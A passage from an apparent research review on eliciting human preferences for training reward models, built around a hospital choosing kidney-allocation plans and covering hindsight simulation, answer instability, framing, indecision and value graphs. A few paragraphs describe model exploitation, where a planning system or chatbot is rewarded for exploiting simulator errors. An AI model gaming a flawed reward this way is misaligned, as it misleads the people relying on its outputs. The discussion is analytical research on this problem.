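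Liang and colleagues prove that judgements in hindsight approach judgements based on all consequences as the simulation gets longer. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1. A simulation of the present step and N further steps then leaves out at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the total value at stake. If the hospital counts each year 3% less than the previous one, a simulation of this year and the next ten could leave out up to 0.97^11, or 72%, of that value. The hospital would have to simulate 76 years to bring this limit below 10%. The share left out may be smaller if the two plans differ little after the first decade, but the hospital would need a reason to expect that.

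### Errors where they matter most

Long simulations are useful only if they are accurate. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two simulated runs through a maze. One run reaches the goal in seven steps, and the other in three because the simulator wrongly lets it pass through a wall. A respondent may reasonably choose the faster run, and the reward model would then learn to favour the simulator's mistake.

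A system that plans in the simulator makes this worse, because it looks for high predicted rewards and will find them wherever the simulator overestimates rewards. Researchers call this model exploitation. The hospital could have the same problem without any AI. If it simulates hundreds of plans from past records and shows people the most promising ones, the selection will favour plans for which the simulator has underestimated deaths. These are likely to be unusual plans, which the records cover least.

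Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking respondents which run is more realistic. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, but replace each run's score with the logarithm of the probability the simulator assigns it. Fitting the model to the answers then corrects the simulator instead of the reward model. With 1,600 answers, mostly about situations where the predictions of several versions of the simulator differed, accuracy in ten-by-ten mazes rose from 88% to 97%. Training a simulator from scratch took far more answers, about a million to match training on 1,000 recorded movements.

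These answers came from a program that knew the correct movements. People would probably do well on mazes too, since nearly everyone can see when a run goes through a wall. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues claim only that people can spot obvious physical errors, and few respondents could tell whether a forecast of 30 deaths should have been 45.

In the apple experiment, human contractors saw visible errors in the clips they rated. Apples appeared and disappeared, and some long clips became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to score a clip zero if it was too blurred to understand, and to treat a doubtful apple as absent. These instructions were sensible, but they mean that some scores reflect the researchers' rule for unclear pictures rather than what the contractors valued.

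When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe act from the simulator's training data, the system's safety did not change significantly. This is probably because contractors gave the lowest score for getting too close to the edge, so the simulator never had to show a fall. Training without unsafe recordings works only when danger has a visible early stage. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe grip differs only slightly from one that drops the cup.

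The simulator was also not accurate enough to check whether the finished system was safe. The researchers chose some of the reward model's settings by testing the system in the actual arena. That arena was itself virtual, so falling off the edge was harmless, but a hospital could not choose between versions of a plan by trying them on patients.

Hindsight simulation prevents the chatbot from misleading the rater if the forecast does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot then has no incentive to distort the forecast. The forecast's accuracy also matters less. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But model exploitation is still possible, because the chatbot influences what the customer buys. If the simulator is too optimistic about certain products, training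 will reward the chatbot for recommending them.

### Facts left out of the description

A forecast can also mislead even when everything in it is correct. Suppose the hospital tells a respondent that 30 people will die on the waiting list under one plan and 40 under another, and she chooses the first. The hospital then adds that 25 patients will die in the year after surgery under the first plan and 10 under the second, because the first plan uses kidneys that surgeons would otherwise reject. The total deaths are now 55 and 50, and she switches to the second plan.

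Her values have not changed, and her first answer was reasonable given what she knew. Asking a thousand more people the original question would only have made the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion. A better statistical model would not have helped, because the data did not include the deaths. The shopping study shows a similar effect in real people. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, average ratings fell by more than a point once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

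Whoever writes the description has considerable influence over the answer. A planner who favours the first plan can truthfully report only deaths on the waiting list, while one who favours the second can truthfully report all deaths. They could also choose between a five-year and a twenty-year forecast, or between the most likely result and the worst plausible one, before deciding how to word the question.

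The hospital can reduce this influence by giving the job to someone with no stake in the result, and by fixing the list of facts before anyone knows which plan those facts support. It could also let supporters of each plan add facts they think are missing. But even an impartial forecaster has to decide which consequences are important enough to include, and that depends partly on the values the survey is supposed to discover. Interviews before the survey would help, as would letting respondents ask for more information before they choose. If many of them ask about deaths after surgery, the hospital should add that figure and ask earlier respondents again.

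## How stable and considered the answers are

Even after reading a complete and fair description, a person may not give the same answer twice. Suppose the hospital asks a respondent in March to compare its two plans, and she prefers 30 deaths with long waits. In April she gets the same query and prefers 40 deaths with short waits. At least four things could explain the difference, and each calls for a different response from the hospital:

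- She made a slip, such as misreading a number or clicking on the wrong plan. The hospital can let her check her answer, or ask a few more times and take the answer she gives most often.
- She has no real opinion, and picked a plan because the query demanded one. Asking again only produces more arbitrary answers, so the hospital should offer "no preference" as an option and give her forced answers little or no weight.
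- She formed an opinion while answering. In March she thought mainly about the deaths, and in April about the years on dialysis. Both matter to her, so the hospital should draw her attention to both and give her time to weigh them.
- She changed her mind, perhaps after talking to a patient. Her newer answer should replace the older one.

Mistaking one of these for another can make things worse. If she chooses the first plan twice and then the second, the hospital's records don't show whether she slipped, changed her mind or has no opinion. Going by her majority answer, the first plan, corrects a slip but overrides her current view if she has changed her mind. If she has no opinion, the majority is due to chance.

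### Asking the same people about kidneys again

Two studies measured how often people reverse their answers about who should get a kidney. In both, people made 60 choices per session, each between two hypothetical patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people would not recognise the pairs.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed only people who answered at least half of the queries. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited many more people for up to five sessions and described each patient in more detail, including the number of dependents, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. They analysed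 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

| | Boerstler and colleagues, first experiment | Boerstler and colleagues, second experiment | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 | 1,410 |
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Facts about each patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Times each repeated pair appeared per session | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average reversal rate, from the most to the least stable pair | 0.5–10% | 0.4–14% | 6–20% |

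The reversal rate, the share of a person's answers that differ from the one she gives most often, makes people look steadier than they are. If someone departs from her usual answer 15% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about a quarter of the time. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have an average reversal rate of only 34% to 38% over the six to ten repetitions that Keswani and colleagues used, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. The least stable of their pairs had a rate of 20%, more than half of what coin tossing would produce. The people who dropped out were probably less careful than those who stayed, so the rates for everyone recruited might be higher.

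People mostly reversed their answers on difficult choices. In the second experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time when nearly everybody agreed on who should get the kidney. The reversal rate was 12–14% for the three pairs that divided people. To measure how difficult a choice was for each person, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to that person's answers and compared the two patients' scores. On the divisive pairs, people reversed their answers more often when the scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same link, and found that people whose choices drew on more facts gave less stable answers.

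The choice model's noise term assumes that people waver over close calls, so this result is consistent with the model. The wavering still matters for the hospital, because close calls are also the most informative about how a person trades one fact against another. Ordinary wavering might also reverse a narrow majority, such as the 52.9% of all answers that favoured patient A in one divisive pair.

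Misclicks explain few of the reversals. In the second experiment, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, though this would not catch misreadings they failed to notice. Haste doesn't obviously explain the reversals either. For each divisive pair, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case they could choose differently on different days and still hold a stable view.

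### Models fitted to unsteady answers

Because reversals on six pairs do not show whether someone's general approach has changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They then used the models to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

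Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from only 60 answers. As a baseline, Boerstler and colleagues invented a respondent who always followed a fixed rule, choosing whoever had waited longer, then breaking ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on. Models of this respondent agreed on 88.6% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the nine-point gap between this respondent and real people as evidence that people change how they decide. This is plausible, but a simple rule may also be easier to learn than the way most people choose, which would explain part of the gap even if nobody had changed.

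Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by whether their repeated answers were stable and whether the models fitted to those answers were stable. Both were stable for 147 people and neither was for 153, with about 50 people in each of the mixed groups. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for those stable in both. For a language model trained on half of everyone's answers, the gap was only five points, but its predictions were worse than the neural networks' for every group.

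Part of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time, so a higher error rate doesn't prove that the model has learned the wrong values. It is more worrying that, for people who were unstable in both respects, models trained on one session usually became less accurate as more queries went by. This would not happen if their answers varied randomly around a fixed view.

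The people with the steadiest answers also changed, relying more and more over the sessions on the fact in the description that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest, in which case the hospital should prefer their early answers. They also suggest that practice may have helped people work out what they cared about, which would make the later answers better. The choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

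### Sorting ratings by cause

One alternative is to infer the cause from what people were judging. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to the data that developers use to train chatbots, building on earlier survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion. Psychologists later described people who do care about a question but form their preference when asked, from whatever comes to mind.

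Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They began with 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. They then kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same, and sorted these by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
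|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion constructed while answering | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

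These numbers do not give an overall error rate, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Calculating a rate would also require counting the identical exchanges that people scored consistently. The larger set of 136 does not give an error rate either. It makes up about 20% of the 683 pairs with similar prompts, but in more than half of the 136 the chatbot had given a different reply, so a different score may have been correct in those cases.

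The categories are also interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as "no real opinion" when they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores, and they acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category and regard this as support for the scheme. The support is weak, because they considered the type of exchange when classifying. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 and later at 100 may also have a steady view of greetings but not know how to express it on a 100-point scale. She would probably give the same answer every time if asked to compare the greeting with a rude reply.

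None of the categories covers people who change their minds. Someone who reconsidered Kanye West between the two ratings would look the same as someone who constructed both opinions on the spot.

### Choices people know well

Inconsistency can be much rarer. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, asked 3,510 professors at American universities which of two journals or conferences they would rather publish in. Each professor first picked the ones that appealed to them, usually between 13 and 18, and then made 46 comparisons on average. Only 3.3% of the answers contradicted the ranking that the researchers fitted to that professor's answers, and 55.7% of professors never contradicted theirs. The rate ranged from 2.2% to 4.1% across academic fields. (An appendix gives the range as 1.6% to 3.2%, which cannot be right if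 the average is 3.3%.)

People may give steady answers about things they know well. Professors think about journals throughout their careers and are affected by their choices, whereas most people in the kidney studies had probably never considered who should get a transplant. The professor's contradictions also tended to involve journals she ranked lower, and she may have had less reason to form a view about those.

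But the 3.3% measures something different from the reversal rates in the kidney studies. Van Buskirk and colleagues checked whether the answers from one short survey were consistent with a ranking fitted to those same answers, rather than repeating the questions days later. Such a ranking would agree with many of the answers even if they were random. The professors could also say they had no preference between two journals, so they did not have to guess on close calls. And comparing two familiar names takes less effort than comparing two patients on eight facts. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

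Testing whether familiarity with a subject makes answers more stable would require asking experts and laypeople the same questions on several occasions. The ventilator experiment gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough to make answers consistent, because clinicians' choices between patients contradicted their favourite policy about as often as laypeople's did. Clinicians may know a lot about ventilators but never have had to decide which patients should go without one.

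### Wording and real stakes

A person can give the same answer every time and still be responding to the wording of the question. The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

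If each group had answered its version ten times, the answers might have been perfectly stable, and a model fitted to either group's answers would have predicted that group well. But the two models would still have recommended opposite programmes. The hospital could make the same mistake by describing one plan by how many patients survive and the other by how many die.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a related effect within individuals. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. In 281 cases, the same person had rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of these the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these differences may not come from the wording, since people also score identical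 exchanges differently, as the PRISM cases show.

Researchers can detect such effects by asking the same question in two wordings, and can sometimes prevent them by including both numbers in one query, such as "200 people live and 400 die." If a respondent's answer still changes with the wording, either her preference is weak or she has not yet realized that the two wordings describe the same outcome.

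All of these queries are hypothetical, so a respondent risks nothing by answering badly. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared imagined choices with real ones. Participants faced a machine that seemed about to give five mice a painful electric shock, and they could press a button to redirect the shock to a single mouse in another cage. They did not know that the shocks were fake. About 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation said they would. Participants' answers to a set of written moral dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

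This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from hypothetical answers, but its implications for learning values are less clear. A person who has seconds to decide while looking at live mice may act in a way she later regrets, so her real choice is not necessarily the better guide to her values. The mouse experiment also asked people whether to intervene or do nothing, while someone allocating a kidney has to choose a patient. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that people process these two kinds of choice differently. The gap between hypothetical and real choices could therefore be smaller or larger for kidney allocation, and an experiment with real patients would be hard to justify.

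### Better answers or only steadier ones

Researchers can make answers more consistent without improving them by discarding people who contradict themselves. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others also removes a more permissive view. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

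People who answer consistently may also be ignoring things they consider important. At the end of their study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants which facts had influenced them. The gap between what people reported and what their choices reflected was widest among those with the most stable answers, who named more facts than they appeared to use. Their answers may have been stable because they followed one or two facts and neglected the rest.

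Researchers need a standard other than consistency to show that a remedy improves answers. The clearest evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, and it supports some remedies better than others.

Repeating the query works well against slips. If a respondent has a settled view, each answer matches it 85% of the time, and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it 94% of the time. Repetition can also bring people closer to the truth. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater when the second guess came three weeks later. This is a reason for the hospital to spread repeated queries over several weeks,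 although repetition cannot correct a misleading description.

The shopping study supports giving people more information, because the chatbots trained on simulated hindsight left customers better off, which is a separate measure from consistency. The link between the number of facts people used and their reversals suggests that more facts can also make answers less consistent. A hospital that judged its descriptions by how consistently people answered might therefore remove facts that people needed.

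The evidence that time to reflect helps is weaker. In the kidney studies, longer deliberation was associated with more reversals, probably because difficult choices cause both. Neither study assigned some people more time than others, so neither can show what extra time does. In *Fast Logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017), people solved reasoning problems quickly and then again without a time limit. Most of those who ended with the correct answer had already given it the first time. Extra minutes seem to help less than one might expect when people have nothing new to think about, although a week to read and ask questions might help more.

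Discussion can give people something new to think about. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses. This is strong evidence that discussion helps people with facts, and a comparison of hospital plans involves many facts. Agreement about values is harder to interpret. A group may converge because someone raised a consideration the others had missed, or because one confident member wore the rest down.

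The hospital can't look up the right trade-off between deaths and years of waiting, so it needs another way to test that part of the answer. It could show the respondent her answers from March and April together and ask which she stands by, and why. Keswani and colleagues also argue that researchers should collect people's reasons as well as their choices. "I misread the number" suggests a slip, and "I don't mind either way" suggests indifference. If she says she had forgotten about dialysis in March, the hospital has a good reason to prefer her April answer. Her explanation could be mistaken, as the participants who named facts they had barely used may have been, but the hospital can check it against her next set of choices.

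## What a choice between two options leaves out

A respondent can answer carefully, and give the same answer every time, without telling the hospital what she wants. She may care about how a rule treats all patients together, but each query shows her only two. Or she may have strong reasons on both sides and be unable to reach a verdict, yet she must still choose. Flanigan and Si examine both problems with one model.

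In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, and each priority ranks every possible decision rule from best to worst. Someone judging kidney rules might want to save as many years of life as possible, to favour her relatives, and to spread deaths fairly between districts. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case, which holds when the effect of a choice on each priority never depends on how the rule treats anyone else and the person always reaches a verdict.

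### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Suppose the hospital receives two kidneys. Each time, one northern and one southern patient need the kidney. They are otherwise alike, and the one who misses out dies. Our respondent cares only that each district's share of the deaths matches its share of the population. We can give every rule a penalty by squaring the gap between each district's actual and fair share and adding the two squares.

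| Where the two deaths occur | Penalty if the districts are equally large | Penalty if 55% of people live in the south |
|---|---|---|
| One in each district | 0 | 0.005 |
| Both in the south | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Both in the north | 0.5 | 0.605 |

We start with equally large districts and ask her who should get the first kidney. Giving it to the northern patient lowers the penalty by 0.5 if the second kidney goes south and raises it by 0.5 if the second goes north. She doesn't know where the second kidney will go, and if she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, the effects cancel out. Her priority then gives her no reason to choose either patient, although she firmly believes that each district should get one kidney.

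If 55% of people live in the south, the effects no longer cancel. Choosing the northern patient now lowers the penalty by 0.6 in one case and raises it by 0.4 in the other, an average improvement of 0.1. She therefore leans towards the northern patient for both kidneys. A model fitted to her answers sends both kidneys north, so the south bears all of the deaths when it should bear 55%. Because the model reproduces her answers perfectly, the hospital gets no warning of the problem.

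These examples adapt two by Flanigan and Si, who prove a general result about the first kind. If a priority's effects cancel out exactly in every query, removing it changes only how noisy the person's answers seem. The priority's weight could be anything from zero to just under 1, and no number of comparisons between individual patients would narrow that range, even if the researcher knew the priority existed.

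Suppose the districts are equally large, and the respondent gives 90% of the weight to spreading deaths fairly and 10% to helping the north, where she grew up. Only her preference for the north affects her answers, so the fitted model sends both kidneys there. By her own priorities, this rule is only a fifth of the way from the worst rule to the best.

Exact cancellation must be rare in practice. When a priority of this kind cancels only partly and mixes with others, the answers may not fit any single set of scores, or may even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A researcher could easily mistake these inconsistencies for carelessness.

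The proof assumes that the respondent gives no special weight to any particular way of treating the other patients. A real respondent might guess that the poorer district usually loses out, and choose its patient for that reason. The hospital would record her concern about the imbalance as a preference for patients from that district, and would keep favouring them after the imbalance had disappeared.

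Asking about whole results avoids much of this. If the hospital asks her to choose between one death in each district and two in the south, she can answer at once. This seems a good reason to compare outcomes instead of individual patients, provided the description lists deaths by district. Comparing outcomes helps less with equal treatment. Flanigan and Si measure equal treatment by taking pairs of cases that differ only in a trait such as the patients' religion and counting how often the rule decides both the same way. A rule can fail this test even if the yearly totals for each religion look fair, so the respondent would need to see the rule itself or the matched cases side by side.

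### An option to treat lives equally

Many people value equal treatment, but a forced choice can hide this. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash, seemed to show that people want cars to favour the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the lives equally. People overwhelmingly chose this option, and wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status.

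The two findings are compatible. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age may still pick the child if she has to pick somebody. Her answer then shows her slight preference for the child but not her much stronger preference that the car ignore age, as in the example of the woman from the north.

But the equality option doesn't settle what the car should do. The car could treat people equally by staying in its lane, choosing at random, or saving the larger group. Some people may also choose equality because it sounds fair or spares them an unpleasant decision. Asking respondents afterward which of these rules they want would help separate those people from the ones with a considered view.

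### Conflict and what forcing costs

Some respondents decide that the lives should be treated equally, but others reach no decision because their priorities conflict strongly. Flanigan and Si quote a participant in an earlier interview study who had to choose between a kidney patient with a dependent and ten years to live, and one with no dependents and 20 years. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Flanigan and Si searched all 20 transcripts from that study for signs of indecision and found at least one in 18 of them. They counted hedging and going back and forth between the patients, which people may also do on the way to a firm decision, so the number of participants who were truly undecided is probably lower.

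The model represents conflict by keeping two totals, one for the weighted reasons favouring each option. Suppose the reasons for patient A add up to 0.45 and those for patient B to 0.40, while in another pair the totals are 0.07 and 0.02. The difference is 0.05 both times, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same split of answers. Yet the respondent is torn over the first pair and hardly cares about the second. Flanigan and Si count a person as indifferent if the sum of the totals is below one threshold, and as conflicted if the sum exceeds it but the difference divided by the sum is below a second threshold. With both thresholds at 0.25, the first pair is a conflict and the second is a case of indifference.

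They then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. They created 40 simulated people, each with different weights on five facts about patients, and gave them three ways of choosing when undecided. The losses below are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst available patients, measured by the simulated person's own weights.

| How the simulated person chose when undecided | Loss in an average decision | Loss in the worst decision |
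|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing a choice did little damage to a typical decision, which is reassuring if a hospital only wants to choose between patients. The worst decisions were much worse, though, and each would concern somebody's life. The estimated weights were also off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. For example, simulated people who followed their most important priority appeared to care about it even more than they did. The hospital should be wary of publishing such weights as the public's values.

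In a second set of simulations, people could answer "undecided". With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 queries was 0.014 (the maximum is 2). Forced choices gave an error of 0.16, even though these simulated people chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons on the two sides nearly balance or are both weak, and few sets of weights fit either case. Letting people specify whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely helped. Forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

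An "undecided" option may help less with real people than with simulated ones. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from random noise, but a tired respondent might click "undecided" to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this, and add that the benefit may be smaller when researchers ask random queries instead of choosing each one based on earlier answers. They cite a kidney experiment in which participants often used an indecision option. This shows that people want the option, but not that they use it only when they are truly undecided.

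### Equal, undecided or incomparable

The reason for an undecided answer may not matter much for estimating weights, but it matters for what the hospital does next. If the respondent is indifferent between two plans, she will accept either. If she hasn't yet worked out which is better, more time or information may help. The plans may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, in which case more thought would not produce a ranking.

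A small improvement can show that someone who cannot choose between two options does not consider them equal. Suppose a respondent cannot choose between two hospital plans, one with 30 deaths and a six-year wait and the other with 40 deaths and a four-year wait. The hospital then reduces the 30 deaths to 29, which she agrees is an improvement. If she considered the original plans exactly equal, she must now prefer the improved plan to the other one. If she still can't choose, she did not consider them equal.

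Suppose the first of two plans prevents ten more deaths than the second but makes the longest wait two years longer. Someone comparing them thinks that preventing one death justifies lengthening the longest wait by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 years, and will not commit to a figure within that range. Preventing ten more deaths then justifies between one and four extra years, so whether the first plan is better depends on the figure. That is still true if it prevents eleven more deaths, which justifies between 1.1 and 4.4 extra years. The first plan is better at every figure in the range only if it prevents more than 20 additional deaths.

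The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incomparability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). But she may simply be unsure. Perhaps a correct figure exists, she knows only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and one death fewer is too little to remove her doubt. The test cannot rule this out. The hospital could give her more facts and several weeks to see whether her range narrows, but a range that stays wide might still reflect ignorance. The test also needs an improvement that she clearly cares about, because someone who finds two options equally trivial may not care about a slight change to one of them either.

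If a person finds two options incomparable, her preferences violate completeness, the first of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so no single utility function can represent them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. The paper suggests replacing single utilities with ranges, or with a separate score for each value. A system using either could report that it has no ranking for a pair, whereas an ordinary reward model always produces one.

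### Whether preferences are too thin

Even a firm preference leaves out the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are too thin to represent values. Values such as honesty, health and beauty are "thick" concepts, which both describe and praise a thing. Calling a hospital honest gives some idea of what it does, unlike calling it better than another hospital.

A choice between two options does not show the reason for it, and the reason matters when a model has to predict choices in new situations. Suppose two respondents both give a kidney to a 30-year-old patient rather than a 70-year-old. One wants to save as many years of life as possible. The other thinks the older patient has already had a fair share of life. They will agree in every case where the younger patient would also live longer. They will disagree about a 30-year-old who would live two more years and a 70-year-old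 who would live ten, and a model trained only on the answers they shared could not predict which patient each respondent would choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model such decisions in three stages. A person first judges the options by each of her values separately. She then tries to weigh these judgements against each other, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has.

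A defender of comparisons can reply that they are evidence of values, not a definition of them. One answer reveals little about a person's values, but many answers together may reveal more. For example, a researcher could ask about a 30-year-old with two years to live to find out which value each respondent holds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They say that an AI system could in principle infer people's values from their decisions, but they suspect that decisions alone may contain too little information.

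The reply works when two values would lead to different answers to a question that someone thinks to ask. It fails for priorities that cancel out in every comparison of individual patients, and for people who have not reconciled their values and so have no complete ranking to discover. The critique therefore seems right that a fitted utility function is not the whole of what a person values, but it doesn't show that researchers should stop asking for comparisons.

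### Learning the reasons behind choices

The obvious way to find out why someone chose an option is to ask them. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used a survey of 1,376 people about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. Sometimes the explanation conflicted with the value the researchers associated with the policy, and in those cases the researchers gave priority to the explanation. For example, someone might support solar subsidies, which suggests a concern for sustainability, but mention only saving money.

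Their estimates of people's values came closer to those of human evaluators when they dealt with such conflicts explicitly. They also tried having the system first question the participants whose choices and explanations differed most, but this did no better than standard ways of deciding whom to ask. The main weakness is that the evaluators were judging other people's values. Explanations can also be wrong, as when some of the kidney participants named facts they had barely used.

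Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, translating each into a formula, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They have not tested this, and the translation could go wrong. For example, "spread deaths fairly" might mean matching deaths to each district's share of the population, or protecting whichever district is worst off. Comparisons between individual patients would still not reveal the weight of a priority that cancels out.

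Researchers can instead start with a list of named values and infer the rest from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons and demonstrations to estimate how well each course of action serves each value, and how much weight each person gives to that value. The result is easier to interpret than a single score, but the paper tests the method only in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of drivers choosing routes. In the driving simulation, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choice doesn't show whether she cares about time or money. The method also cannot discover a value missing from the list, and because it adds up weighted values, it ranks the options even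 for someone who is torn between them.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use pairwise comparisons of values instead of outcomes. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The chatbot asked what each participant would pay attention to in such a situation and wrote the answer on a "values card". Participants then read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser or answered "not sure".

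The votes form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph, a network of 85 values and 100 arrows, in which each arrow leads from one value to a wiser one in a given context. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which passes support for one value on to any value that people consider wiser. When they showed participants where their own value ranked, 89% thought its place was fair. On abortion, the value that women with relevant experience had most often expressed rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, although the method gave those women no extra weight. The same value fell slightly when the ranking was based on direct votes.

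This is encouraging evidence that people can agree about values on a divisive subject. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. All the participants were American, and at the time Klingefjord and colleagues had not tested a model trained on the graph. They also say that the method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose. It might help the hospital decide how to talk to patients, but not which of two patients should get the kidney.

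## How many comparisons are needed, and which to ask

To choose between plans or patients, the hospital still needs some kind of ranking. The number of comparisons this takes depends on what the hospital assumes about people's preferences. In the most cautious approach, it assumes only that respondents are consistent, then lists every outcome and sorts the list by pairwise comparisons.

Three plans can be ranked in six ways. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so two answers can distinguish only four rankings and the hospital needs a third. For 1,000 outcomes, there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 rankings. Halving that number until one ranking remains takes about 8,530 answers, and no sorting method can guarantee fewer. For 100,000 outcomes, the minimum is about 1.5 million. Rough estimates for sorting N outcomes often use the formula N log N. The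 logarithm should be to base two because a comparison has two possible answers. Using base ten would give only 3,000 answers for 1,000 outcomes and 500,000 for 100,000.

At ten seconds per answer, one person would need almost 24 hours to rank 1,000 outcomes and about two years of full-time work to rank 100,000. If the hospital only wants to find the best of 1,000 outcomes, a knockout tournament takes 999 comparisons, but if the winner turned out to be unaffordable, the hospital would know little about the alternatives.

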